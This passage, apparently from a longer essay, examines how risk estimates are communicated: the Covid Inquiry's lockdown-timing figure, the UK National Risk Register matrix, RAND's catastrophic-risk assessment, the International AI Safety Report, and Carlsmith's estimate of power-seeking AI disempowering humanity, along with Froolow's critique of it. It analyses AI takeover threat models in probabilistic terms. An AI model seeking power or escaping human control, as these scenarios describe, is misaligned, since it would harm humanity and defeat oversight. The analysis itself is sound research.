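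The Inquiry's secretary replied the same day in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and blamed the effort to condense 800 pages into a short, accessible summary. A spokesperson used almost the same words in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Connah conceded much less on the counterfactual. He wrote that the paper had not made clear that it allowed for voluntary restrictions in the week before lockdown, and that Ferguson's later confirmation "does not change the position".

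He has a point, because the paper refers only to "locking down a week earlier" and Ferguson's witness statement also mentions only the lockdown. A careful reader of both would have made the same mistake as the Inquiry. The authors could easily have prevented it with wording like that of the 2022 study, whose abstract names both "voluntary social distancing and mandatory lockdown measures" and then covers what would have happened if "these interventions" had come sooner. Still, the Inquiry had Ferguson's statement for more than two years before publishing its report, and one question to him would have cleared the matter up.

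Connah's main defence was that Hallett based her conclusion on all the evidence, and that the model only illustrated it. The Inquiry had examined 166 witnesses, according to The Irish Times. One of them, in an article carried by allAfrica, *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, thinks governments should prioritise avoiding lockdowns, but agrees that most witnesses thought the March 2020 lockdown came a week too late and that the Inquiry was justified in saying so. This supports Hallett's finding that earlier action would have saved "many thousands of lives", but not the specific figure of 23,000, because agreement that the lockdown was late doesn't establish how many deaths the delay caused.

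Unlike the NRC, which had withdrawn the reactor study's summary, the Inquiry did not withdraw its own. It promised to publish the reply alongside the report, and its *Inquiry Module Reports* page now mentions both letters. Neither letter discusses the "In Brief" summary, although its phrase "modelling shows" is hardly more cautious than "modelling has established".

### Critics of the model

Better wording would not satisfy everyone. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, the statisticians Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt the 2020 version of the Imperial model and concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using it to say how many people would have died under a different timetable. They object to the structure of the model, and the 95% interval is calculated on the assumption that this structure is correct.

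Wood and Wit focused on how the model represents changes in people's behaviour. The rate at which infected people transmit the virus can change direction only on 12 dates, which the Imperial team chose to match government announcements and interventions. In March 2020 these were the 16th, the 23rd and the 25th. The model has no such date for the advice on self-isolation on 13 March or the closure of schools and hospitality on the 20th. Wood and Wit replaced this with a curve that could bend at any time to fit the data. They also changed two assumptions about how quickly people fall ill and reach hospital, to match the papers that the Imperial team had cited for them.

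In the original, the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects, was well above 1 until the lockdown, so the epidemic was still growing. In the rebuilt version, *R* had probably fallen below 1 some days before the lockdown. If so, the voluntary measures and early closures did more than the Imperial team implied, and England was closer to the second row of the table than to the first. Introducing all the measures earlier could still have saved many lives, but less of the benefit would have come from the lockdown.

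Wood and Wit's version keeps most of the original structure, and they accept that most of its flaws affect their results too. They also say that their finding does not mean lockdowns had no effect. Knock and colleagues cite other British studies that agree with them that only national lockdowns consistently brought *R* below 1.

A more basic objection applies to any model used to estimate the effect of changing when a policy began. A model can match past data by getting only the timing and size of a fall in transmission right, but to predict what would have happened under another policy, it also has to get the cause right. Some people stayed at home in March 2020 because the government told them to, and others because the news frightened them. Ferguson accepts that spontaneous changes in behaviour may have been important. Ministers could have made their announcements a week earlier, but they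 could not have brought the frightening news forward. A model that attributes all of the fall to government policy will therefore overstate what earlier action could have achieved. Wood and Wit make a similar complaint about the weather and other influences that the model does not separate from policy.

### Who should decide that a result is "established"?

Connah treated "established" as a drafting error, but someone had to decide how firmly to state the result. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether scientists should make that decision. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they cannot avoid it. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, it takes more evidence to accept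 that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

The dispute over lockdown timing fits Rudner's account well, because the two sides worry about different mistakes. Ferguson's team feared that hospitals would be overwhelmed. Wood and Wit open their paper with the harm that economic shocks do to health. They estimate that the UK population will lose at least 9 million years of life to the effects of the 2008 crisis, compared with about 3 million for a barely controlled Covid epidemic. They offer these numbers only to show the scale of the risk, not to forecast the effects of lockdown. But someone worried about economic harm will reasonably demand more evidence before accepting that earlier lockdowns save lives.

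Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let decision-makers weigh the consequences. The same result may inform many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof will suit them all. Paté-Cornell divides the work between analysts and decision-makers in the same way.

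If the Inquiry followed Jeffrey's advice, it would replace "established" with something like "According to the model, there is a 97.5% chance that acting a week earlier would have prevented at least 10,000 deaths by 1 July." (This assumes that the true number is equally likely to fall above or below the interval.) A health minister could use that sentence to plan, and a lawyer trying to assign blame for a particular number of deaths could see that it isn't enough to do so.

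Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it is the right one, and so has already decided that the evidence for it is good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. That answer works better for one person's hunch than for a probability from a model, because people have to build the model and decide when to stop testing it.

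Ferguson's witness statement gives good examples from Report 9, the Imperial team's influential paper of 16 March 2020. The team had no data on how easily children caught the virus, so it made what he calls the "conservative" assumption that they were as susceptible as adults. This probably made school closures look more effective than they were. The team also did only limited testing of other assumptions before publishing, because the model was slow to run and time was short. Both choices depended partly on which mistake would be worse. In an emergency, a two-week delay to refine the probabilities can do more harm than an error in them.

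So values enter the calculation well before anyone reports a probability, but this does not mean that modellers, or the people who summarise their work, should call a result established. If modellers disclose an assumption about children or a choice of dates, critics can change it and run the model again, as Wood and Wit did. Readers cannot do that if they are told only that the result is established. Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore still useful, even if scientists cannot follow it perfectly.

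### Would it help if advisers said what they think?

Another problem with the 97.5% in the Jeffrey-style sentence is that it is correct only if the model's structure is correct, and the modellers list ways in which that structure is too simple. To address this, the philosopher James Nguyen proposed in 2024 that advisers report what they themselves expect to happen, after allowing for the ways in which the model may be wrong, and explain how they reached that view.

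Nguyen's main example is also Report 9. It predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if the government did nothing, without discussing how the country might differ from the model. The government's modelling committee did somewhat better that day. It drew on four papers and stated its conclusions in words such as "likely" and "very unlikely", but did not explain how it had combined the papers. Nguyen wants both to follow the IPCC, which sometimes treats a range as less certain than its models imply.

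One worry is that this substitutes an expert's opinion for a calculation that anyone can repeat. Nguyen replies that the calculation already depends on the modellers' choices, and that others can examine an adjustment if the expert explains it. Another worry is that advisers in a crisis have no time for this, but the people who built a model usually know its weaknesses already and can describe them without new data. The Inquiry was also not working in a crisis.

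Ferguson had already made such a judgement in June 2020, when he told a parliamentary committee that acting a week earlier might have halved the number of deaths. A four-day doubling time implies a cut of about 70%, and he called the lower figure "deliberately conservative" in his witness statement. It was close to the paper's 47%. But anyone who heard only "halved" would have taken it for his best estimate rather than a cautious one. The sea-level planners who misread the IPCC's "likely" ranges had the same difficulty. Nguyen's requirement that advisers explain their adjustments therefore matters as much as the adjustments themselves.

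An adviser who followed Nguyen's proposal might have written to the Inquiry: "If the government had brought forward both the voluntary measures and the lockdown by a week, I think it would probably have prevented between 10,000 and 35,000 deaths by July. I cannot say how many of those an earlier lockdown would have prevented on its own." These sentences are invented, but they would fit in an executive summary and would have met both of the regulator's objections. The greatest improvement is the description of the counterfactual. An adviser who has to say what would have happened in England must first work out what the government would have done differently, which isn't necessary when copying "lockdown a week earlier" from a paper.

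Nguyen's proposal does not settle whose judgement to report. Ferguson and Wood would probably have given the Inquiry different answers, and it would have missed the disagreement if it had heard only from the model's author. The proposal also raises the question of where advice should stop. Ferguson believes that scientists should not use their position to campaign for policies, since they have no more democratic right than other citizens to choose them. Yet he recognises that Report 9 proposed a strategy when it called suppressing the epidemic "the only viable strategy at the current time". Nguyen proposes only that advisers give an opinion about how many people would die, which they can do without recommending a lockdown.

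An adviser cannot stop someone else from shortening the advice. The Inquiry's report used the words "estimated" and "could have", but both are missing from page 5 of the executive summary. Connah says the Inquiry now checks the statistics in its summaries more thoroughly, but he does not say whether the scientists who produce a figure will see the sentence about it before it is published. The Inquiry has published three more reports since his letter.

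## Government assessments of catastrophic risk: bands, matrices and reports without probabilities

Officials who plan for national emergencies have to compare dozens of threats, from water shortages to nuclear war, each with a different kind of evidence. The British government plots every threat on a chart. RAND, an American research organisation, assessed six threats to civilisation and estimated probabilities only where it thought this feasible. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the risks of AI mainly in words.

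### How a risk gets its square on the British matrix

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It is for people who prepare for emergencies, including businesses and charities, and covers 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) introduces the register to new readers in 24 pages and reproduces its *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other.

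For each risk, a government department writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, an unknown disease makes half the population ill. In the river flooding scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses electricity and telecommunications for several more. A government method paper, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), explains that using such a scenario for every risk prevents officials from comparing the best case for one with the worst case for another.

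The department then estimates the chance that its scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For terrorism and other malicious acts, the period is two years because those threats change faster. Officials judge the likelihood of these acts by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. The department scores impact by rating seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services and the economy, from 0 to 5 and combining the ratings. Outside experts challenge the result. The table shows the likelihood bands and example bands for deaths and cost from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

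| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each step up the likelihood scale multiplies probability by about five, and each step up the impact scale multiplies deaths by about five. Adding each risk's two scores therefore ranks the risks roughly by expected deaths. This works less well for expected cost, because each step up the impact scale multiplies cost by ten.

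The different time periods also distort comparisons. A 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, while a 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year. The yearly chances of a cyber attack and a flood with the same likelihood score can therefore differ by a factor of 2.5, even if officials estimated both correctly.

### Two risks in one square

In the 2026 risk matrix, a pandemic and a failure of the water supply both have a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, therefore calls them the two most severe risks facing the country.

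The two risks could still differ enormously in expected deaths. Suppose the next pandemic had a 25% chance of happening and would kill 227,000 people in the UK, as Covid did, while a water failure had a 5% chance and would kill 2,000. Both would belong in this square, but the expected deaths would be about 57,000 for the pandemic and 100 for the water failure. The figures for water are invented, and the real scenario was scored mainly on how much it would disrupt essential services. Health and energy ministers would want to know which kind of harm put a risk in the top row, but the matrix does not show this.

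The problem is worst in the top row because it has no upper limit. An event that killed 1,001 people and one that killed everybody in Britain would both score 5. The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, which is also a weakness of the IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely". Using a reasonable worst case already excludes the most extreme scenarios, which for some hazards account for most of the expected harm, as the 9.1% tail did for the flood-prone city.

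The water risk also shows how uncertain a score can be. It moved from the bottom row, "minor", in the 2025 edition to the top row a year later. On the cost scale, that is a rise from millions of pounds to tens of billions. According to the UK government's guide, the score changed because further analysis found much more serious effects on essential services than officials had expected. A water company that used the 2025 matrix to set its priorities would have ranked this risk near the bottom.

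In the UK government's 2025 edition, officials gave each score a confidence rating and drew lines around the dot on each risk's own page to show the possible error. The combined matrix, which most readers will turn to first, omits both and shows only the risks' reference numbers.

For some of the most sensitive risks, the 2025 matrix gives only the average score of several scenarios. Because the scales are logarithmic, this is close to taking a geometric mean, as the reactor study did for its control rods. Suppose one attack has a 0.1% chance of killing 5,000 people, which scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and another has a 50% chance of killing four people, which scores 5 and 1. Their average is a single dot in the middle of the matrix, so readers can't see that one of the attacks could be catastrophic.

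### Cox, the House of Lords and the government's defence

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the general case against such charts in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). The first fault he described, which he called range compression, is that very different risks can receive the same rating. In the British matrix, expected deaths can vary by a factor of 25 even within a square that has upper and lower limits on both likelihood and deaths. For example, a 5% chance of 201 deaths and a 25% chance of 1,000 deaths both score 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact.

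Cox also showed that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. On the British scales, a 4.9% chance of 1,000 deaths scores 3 for likelihood, while a 5.1% chance of 201 deaths scores 4. Both have the same impact score, so the second ranks higher, although its expected death toll is only about a fifth of the first's. The Torino scale for asteroids has similar jumps at its boundaries. For squares with upper and lower limits for both likelihood and impact, a reader can be confident which of two risks has the higher expected toll only if their total scores differ by at least two.

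His harshest finding was that a matrix can do worse than random choice when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones, as they often are with disasters. The British matrix is probably less vulnerable to this than one with evenly spaced bands, because risks with similar expected deaths lie along the same diagonal. He also objected that money should go where it reduces risk the most, and the British matrix, like any other, does not show what each precaution would cost or achieve. Two risks can appear side by side on it even if £10m would halve one and barely affect the other.

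A House of Lords committee complained in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the government's assessment was too secretive, covered only the next two years, and gave too little attention to how one emergency can set off another. The government has since extended the period for non-malicious risks to five years and brought in more outside experts. The 2026 guide describes how a national power cut could quickly disable water and communications, but the matrix still plots these failures as separate risks.

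The government has two reasons for keeping the matrix simple. First, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, a single five-point scale allows "like-for-like comparison" and helps people visualise the risks. Second, the government uses the results to prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, because it cannot predict exactly which emergency will happen.

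The second reason is the stronger one. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy a backup generator needs to know that several plausible events could cut off the electricity for days, but the exact probability of each makes little difference. A scenario is also more useful than a probability for working out how much fuel to store. But the Treasury could not use the matrix to divide a budget between pandemics and water supplies, because it gives neither the expected harm nor the benefit of spending.

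Planning around one scenario also risks assuming that the plan will suit others. Before 2023 the register's pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness, and officials assumed that a plan for influenza would largely suit other respiratory diseases. Covid tested that assumption, and the government now says it uses several varied scenarios to assess impacts.

The UK government does not give artificial intelligence its own place on the risk matrix because it treats AI as a *chronic* risk, a long-term challenge that gradually weakens security or the economy. It assesses such risks separately because it finds probabilities less useful for them. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Jarvis (2026), answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 edition already mentioned AI as a chronic risk. The government's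 guide to the 2026 edition keeps that classification and covers how AI could worsen other risks, such as cyber attacks. The classification is reasonable for gradual effects, but a sudden loss of control would be an acute emergency for which planners would have no scenario.

### RAND's assessment of six threats

In 2022 the US Congress asked for an assessment of disasters much larger than most of those in the British register. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act defines an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). The Department of Homeland Security had to coordinate the assessment, and RAND carried it out.

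*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. It describes each threat's causes and uncertainties, and whether the risk would change over the next decade. It does not put the threats on a common scale, and it estimates likelihood and consequences only "where feasible", according to the abstract, which the bookseller Menrva Books (2024) reproduces.

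Probabilities are easiest to estimate for asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, because craters and layers of ash record how often large ones have happened. Pandemics also have a historical record, but it is a poor guide to diseases that people might engineer. There has never been a global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, so any probability for those must come from judgement or from a model of how one might start. A table of six probabilities would make these estimates look equally reliable.

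Because of RAND's restraint, readers cannot rank all six threats by expected harm, but they do get a direction for each one. In a newsletter, RAND said that overall risk has been rising and will probably keep rising, although the risk from supervolcanoes and asteroids should stay constant. A trend helps a government decide what to monitor, but not how much to spend. A risk that doubles from one in a million a year to two in a million is still much smaller than a steady risk of one in 10,000 a year.

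RAND also compared the threats by the quality of the evidence and by how far the damage would spread. The contents list on the document library Policy Commons shows that RAND used both to suggest how to manage each risk. This resembles the IPCC's separation of confidence from likelihood, and it gives officials a reason to treat a well-understood threat differently from a poorly understood one, which the British matrix does not.

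The recommendations follow the same logic. According to a summary from the Argentine defence university UNDEF, they include plans and strategies for risks whose assessments have adequate evidence, and federally funded research to reduce uncertainty about catastrophic risks. It makes sense to plan for asteroids now because engineers know roughly what a deflection mission would involve. But if officials took the advice to mean that plans must wait for good evidence, they would postpone action on the least understood threats, which could be the largest.

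RAND published a 12-page brief alongside its 236-page report. The brief has a separate section on probability and uncertainty, so people who read only the brief can still learn why some numbers are missing. The assessment's age may be a bigger obstacle to using it. According to PolicyRisk, a reference site, the law requires a new assessment only every ten years. That is often enough for supervolcanoes, but a 2024 assessment of AI will be of little use in the early 2030s.

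### The layers of the *International AI Safety Report*

The AI report has a much shorter cycle. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, appeared in February, 13 months after the first. Governments commissioned the report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but these gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full control of the text. Unlike at the IPCC, no delegation could demand a deletion, but ministers can also more easily ignore a finding that their government never approved.

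Readers can choose how much to read. The full report has about 150 pages of main text, and each section opens with a box of key information. A separate extended summary for policymakers is shorter, and the executive summary is three pages long, preceded by a one-page list of recent developments.

The one-page list omits some of the report's qualifications. It states that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, "can now reliably complete" some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The chapter on future capabilities gives the corresponding figure as an 80% success rate on a set of test tasks. It cautions that 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions, and that the tests omit the messier parts of real work. Most ministers will take "reliably" to mean a much higher rate, in the same way that "established" overstated the Covid model.

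The section on biological weapons has a similar gap. In the full text, Bengio and colleagues describe a recent study in which AI models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did with harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small, used older models and may have recruited unrepresentative participants. The executive summary mentions none of these studies and reports only that several developers added safeguards because they "could not exclude the possibility" that their models would help novices. This is accurate, but it would be true whether the chance was 1% or 60%.

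### Disagreement without a scale

Where the IPCC would give a likelihood or a confidence level, Bengio and colleagues usually write that experts disagree and describe each side. Their best passages also identify the cause of the disagreement. Some economists expect AI to have modest effects on employment, while others expect large falls in jobs and wages. Bengio and colleagues trace much of this difference to whether economists assume that AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. A labour minister can use that explanation, for example by tracking which tasks firms are handing over to AI.

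Elsewhere the report mentions a dispute without showing how many experts hold each view. "Some experts argue" could mean half the field or three people. The report also states that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that it calls for action. The executive summary lists eight risks without probabilities. This avoids false precision, but it leaves a minister unable to tell which risk deserves attention first. The full report describes the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as uncertain. AI developers, by contrast, rate the risks of their own models, sometimes with a phrase such as "very low".

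The full report does include probabilities from forecasting studies, but the clearest examples concern AI's future capabilities, not the harm it will cause. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction.

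That difference could change a decision. Suppose a government can spend £10m now on a contingency plan that would save £100m if progress sped up that much. The plan is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%, so the specialists' estimate supports it and the superforecasters' does not. If the plan cost £5m, either estimate would justify it. Officials can work this out from the full report, but not from the executive summary, which says only that a dramatic acceleration is plausible.

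### Four courses to 2030

For the longer term, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

| Course of progress | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Quick at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable and dependent on human help | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
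| Slows | Useful assistants that can carry out longer tasks on a computer | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks | Five decades of steady gains in computer chips |
| Accelerates | A match for people, or better, at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The writers call all four plausible and say there is little agreement about which is most likely. The set includes a future in which very little happens, so unlike the British register's single worst case, it does not push readers towards alarm. But numbering the four options may lead readers to assume that each has a 25% chance, which nobody has claimed. The executive summary compresses them into one sentence and merges the first two. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2026) repeats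 this shorter version.

A government can use the scenarios to test a policy. A rule that companies must report serious incidents costs little and would be useful in any of the four futures, so ministers can adopt it without knowing how likely each one is. A large programme to support displaced workers might be worthwhile only in the last two, so ministers need at least a rough probability to decide whether to fund it in advance. Officials can also use the scenarios to decide what to look for. For instance, AI systems improved considerably during 2026, which is already evidence against the scenario in which progress stops soon after 2025.

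Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues try to help by collecting what researchers know and listing the gaps, but they make no policy recommendations.

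The dilemma is less severe for measures that a government can easily reverse, such as the flood-prone city's one-year contract or a temporary reporting rule for AI companies. The case for waiting is stronger for a law that shapes an entire industry for decades, because it is harder to undo. Ministers can judge how reversible a measure is without a forecast of AI, but they would still need someone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to decide how much to pay for protection in the meantime.

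## The probability of an AI catastrophe: a single figure or a distribution

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had the same difficulty with core melts, so it broke the accident into steps and multiplied their probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did the same for AI and estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070. Others have disputed his numbers, his choice of steps and whether governments should use such figures.

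### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that can make plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion. Such a system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal, including goals its designers never intended. The middle column gives the probability of each step if all the earlier steps have happened.

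| Step, by 2070 | Probability of this step | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5.4% |
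| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, whether or not it kills everyone. People who quote his result may also be referring to different rows. Hadshar compared forecasts in a report written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies expert prediction, and listed Carlsmith's figure as about 14%, which matches the fourth row.

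Carlsmith acknowledged that his 5% estimate was unstable. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% partly "depending on my mood". But these ranges are in a footnote, not the abstract. He published a number because he thought it would lead to more productive disagreement than a phrase such as "significant risk".

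He also warned that multiplying the probabilities of several steps can make the estimate too low. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, so they may set the later probabilities too low. They also avoid giving very high probabilities, so each extra step tends to lower the product. As a check, he recast the argument in three steps, 65% × 35% × 20%, and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in six steps. He would have added a percentage point or two because a catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps.

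In a note added to his report in May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% without saying which steps had changed. Raising the third step from 40% to 80% would double the result, as would raising each of the first five steps by about a seventh. The first change would give a foundation a strong reason to fund research on making AI safe, while the second would not favour any particular kind of work.

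### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Later in 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI was invented, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans. A health economist who posts online as Froolow entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which replaced each of Carlsmith's single values with a distribution.

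The data came from 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. Froolow adapted the steps to match the fund's question by assuming that AI had been invented, setting no deadline and separating AI that escapes control from AI that people misuse. The results are therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. Multiplying the average answers gave 97.2% × 72.8% × 62.5% × 85.1% × 57.0% × 87.2% = 18.7%.

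Froolow then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", a 2018 paper on why we see no signs of alien life. The paper showed that the average number of civilisations could be large even if ours was most likely the only one, because a few possible universes with very many civilisations would raise the average.

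About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The headline figure was 1.6%, a geometric mean, which gives low results much more weight than an ordinary average does. Froolow preferred to show the whole distribution, warning that "means are misleading". The main claim was that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. Froolow advised funders to find out whether this is true and to prepare separate plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world.

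### Three steps and eight cases

A smaller example shows where the low results come from. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the others. The three probabilities then have eight equally likely combinations.

| Steps with a probability of 0.9 | Number of cases | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
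| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

If the risk is the product of three independent probabilities, each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, its mean is 12.5%, but it is under 10% in seven of the eight possible cases. A single 0.1 cuts the product by nine-tenths, and a 0.9 elsewhere cannot make up for it. The case in which all three probabilities are 0.9 accounts for 73% of the mean.

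Froolow is right that anyone who multiplies several very uncertain probabilities should expect most of the results to fall below the average. But it does not follow that people have overestimated the average, which is the essay's more radical claim. In the example, someone who estimated 12.5% was correct.

### Which average a decision needs

Suppose the catastrophe in the example would cost £100bn, and a government can eliminate the risk for £5bn. At the mean probability of 12.5%, the expected loss is £12.5bn, so the protection is well worth buying. Froolow's kind of average gives 3.2% for the same eight cases, which would put the expected loss at £3.2bn, less than the price of the protection. A government that wants the lowest average cost needs the ordinary mean, as the city with the flood barriers did.

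Froolow calculated the geometric mean from odds. This method converts each of *n* probabilities to odds (20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. One commenter tested it with a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary mean is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which would lead people to refuse a good bet.

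The same commenter put the ordinary mean of Froolow's simulations at 9.65%, six times the headline figure. When the steps are independent, that mean should equal the product of the steps' means, which the essay appears to give as 18.7%. The two results probably differ because the averages reported for the steps were themselves geometric means of odds, which can exceed the ordinary mean when most answers are high. A funder comparing these figures could easily mistake the effect of a different averaging method for new evidence about AI.

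The geometric mean is better used to combine several experts' opinions about one quantity. If three experts say one in 1,000, one in 100 and one in 10, the ordinary mean is 3.7% and depends almost entirely on the most worried expert. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1%, and some forecasters consider it a good default for people with similar knowledge. But it can be very sensitive to extreme scepticism. If nine experts say 10% and a tenth says one in a trillion, the ordinary mean is 9% but the geometric mean of the odds is 0.9%.

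*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, found 13 of 161 predictions at or below about one in eight trillion. Some forecasters entered exactly zero. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, and the analyst excluded the zeros on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident. Froolow dealt with the same problem by changing answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%. These choices are defensible, but a minister who sees only the average cannot tell that answers were excluded or changed.

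The commenter suggested combining the experts' answers to each step geometrically, carrying the remaining uncertainty through the calculation, and taking an ordinary mean at the end. Froolow saw no principled reason to insist on either average and thought that arguing about it distracted from the distribution. But the choice of average can determine whether a funder goes ahead with a project. Taking an ordinary mean at the end is right for anyone making a bet or buying protection, but the best way to combine the experts' answers is still open to debate.

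Froolow's advice to find out which world we live in still holds despite this criticism. If the government in the example could learn the true risk before paying, it would buy the protection in only four of the eight cases. Its average cost would fall from £5bn to £2.85bn, so the knowledge would be worth up to £2.15bn.

But a distribution has this value only if it describes something a study could reveal. The commenter pointed out that a 10% risk could be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and a nine-in-ten chance of 0.1%. Analysts can produce any of these by choosing what to treat as unknown. Froolow's distribution describes how 42 people disagreed, and further research might not settle that disagreement.

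### Are the experts' answers independent?

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so they account for one step making the next more likely, but not for the possibility that someone who misjudges one step misjudges the others in the same direction. If AI turns out to be much easier to control than most researchers expect, for example, the third, fourth and fifth steps may all deserve lower probabilities.

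If the probabilities in the three-step example are equally likely to be all 0.1 or all 0.9, each step is as uncertain as before, but the risk is either 0.1% or 72.9%. The mean risk rises from 12.5% to 36.5%, and the chance that the risk is under 10% falls from seven in eight to one in two.

Froolow admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers are linked in this way. Picking each answer from a different person breaks any link, because it can pair an optimist's view of one step with a pessimist's view of the next. A simple check would be to multiply each respondent's six answers together and look at the spread of the 42 results. This would preserve each person's overall view but would not show whether it was right.

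*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Much of their disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview. When experts divide into two camps like this, describing both views is more informative than giving an average that hardly anyone believes.

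The experts' estimates are not independent of one another. Carlsmith noted that he talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, whom he described as heavily selected for being worried about it. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Surveying 590 such people would reduce random error in the average but would not correct a bias they share.

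### What a fixed chain of steps leaves out

Froolow's simulations vary the numbers but keep the same steps, so they cover parameter uncertainty but almost no structural uncertainty. Froolow did a modest test of structural uncertainty by merging some steps, which reduced the share of very low results but barely changed the geometric mean.

In a later essay, Froolow argued that people who study AI risk spend far more effort refining probabilities than questioning the structure of the model. Froolow had found only one fully specified model of AI catastrophe, Carlsmith's, and it does not account for when events happen. Researchers might learn to make AI safe before a catastrophe, or another disaster might come first. Froolow therefore turned Carlsmith's chain of steps into a model of which outcome happens first. Using average probabilities from the same survey and varying estimates of timing,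 this change lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%.

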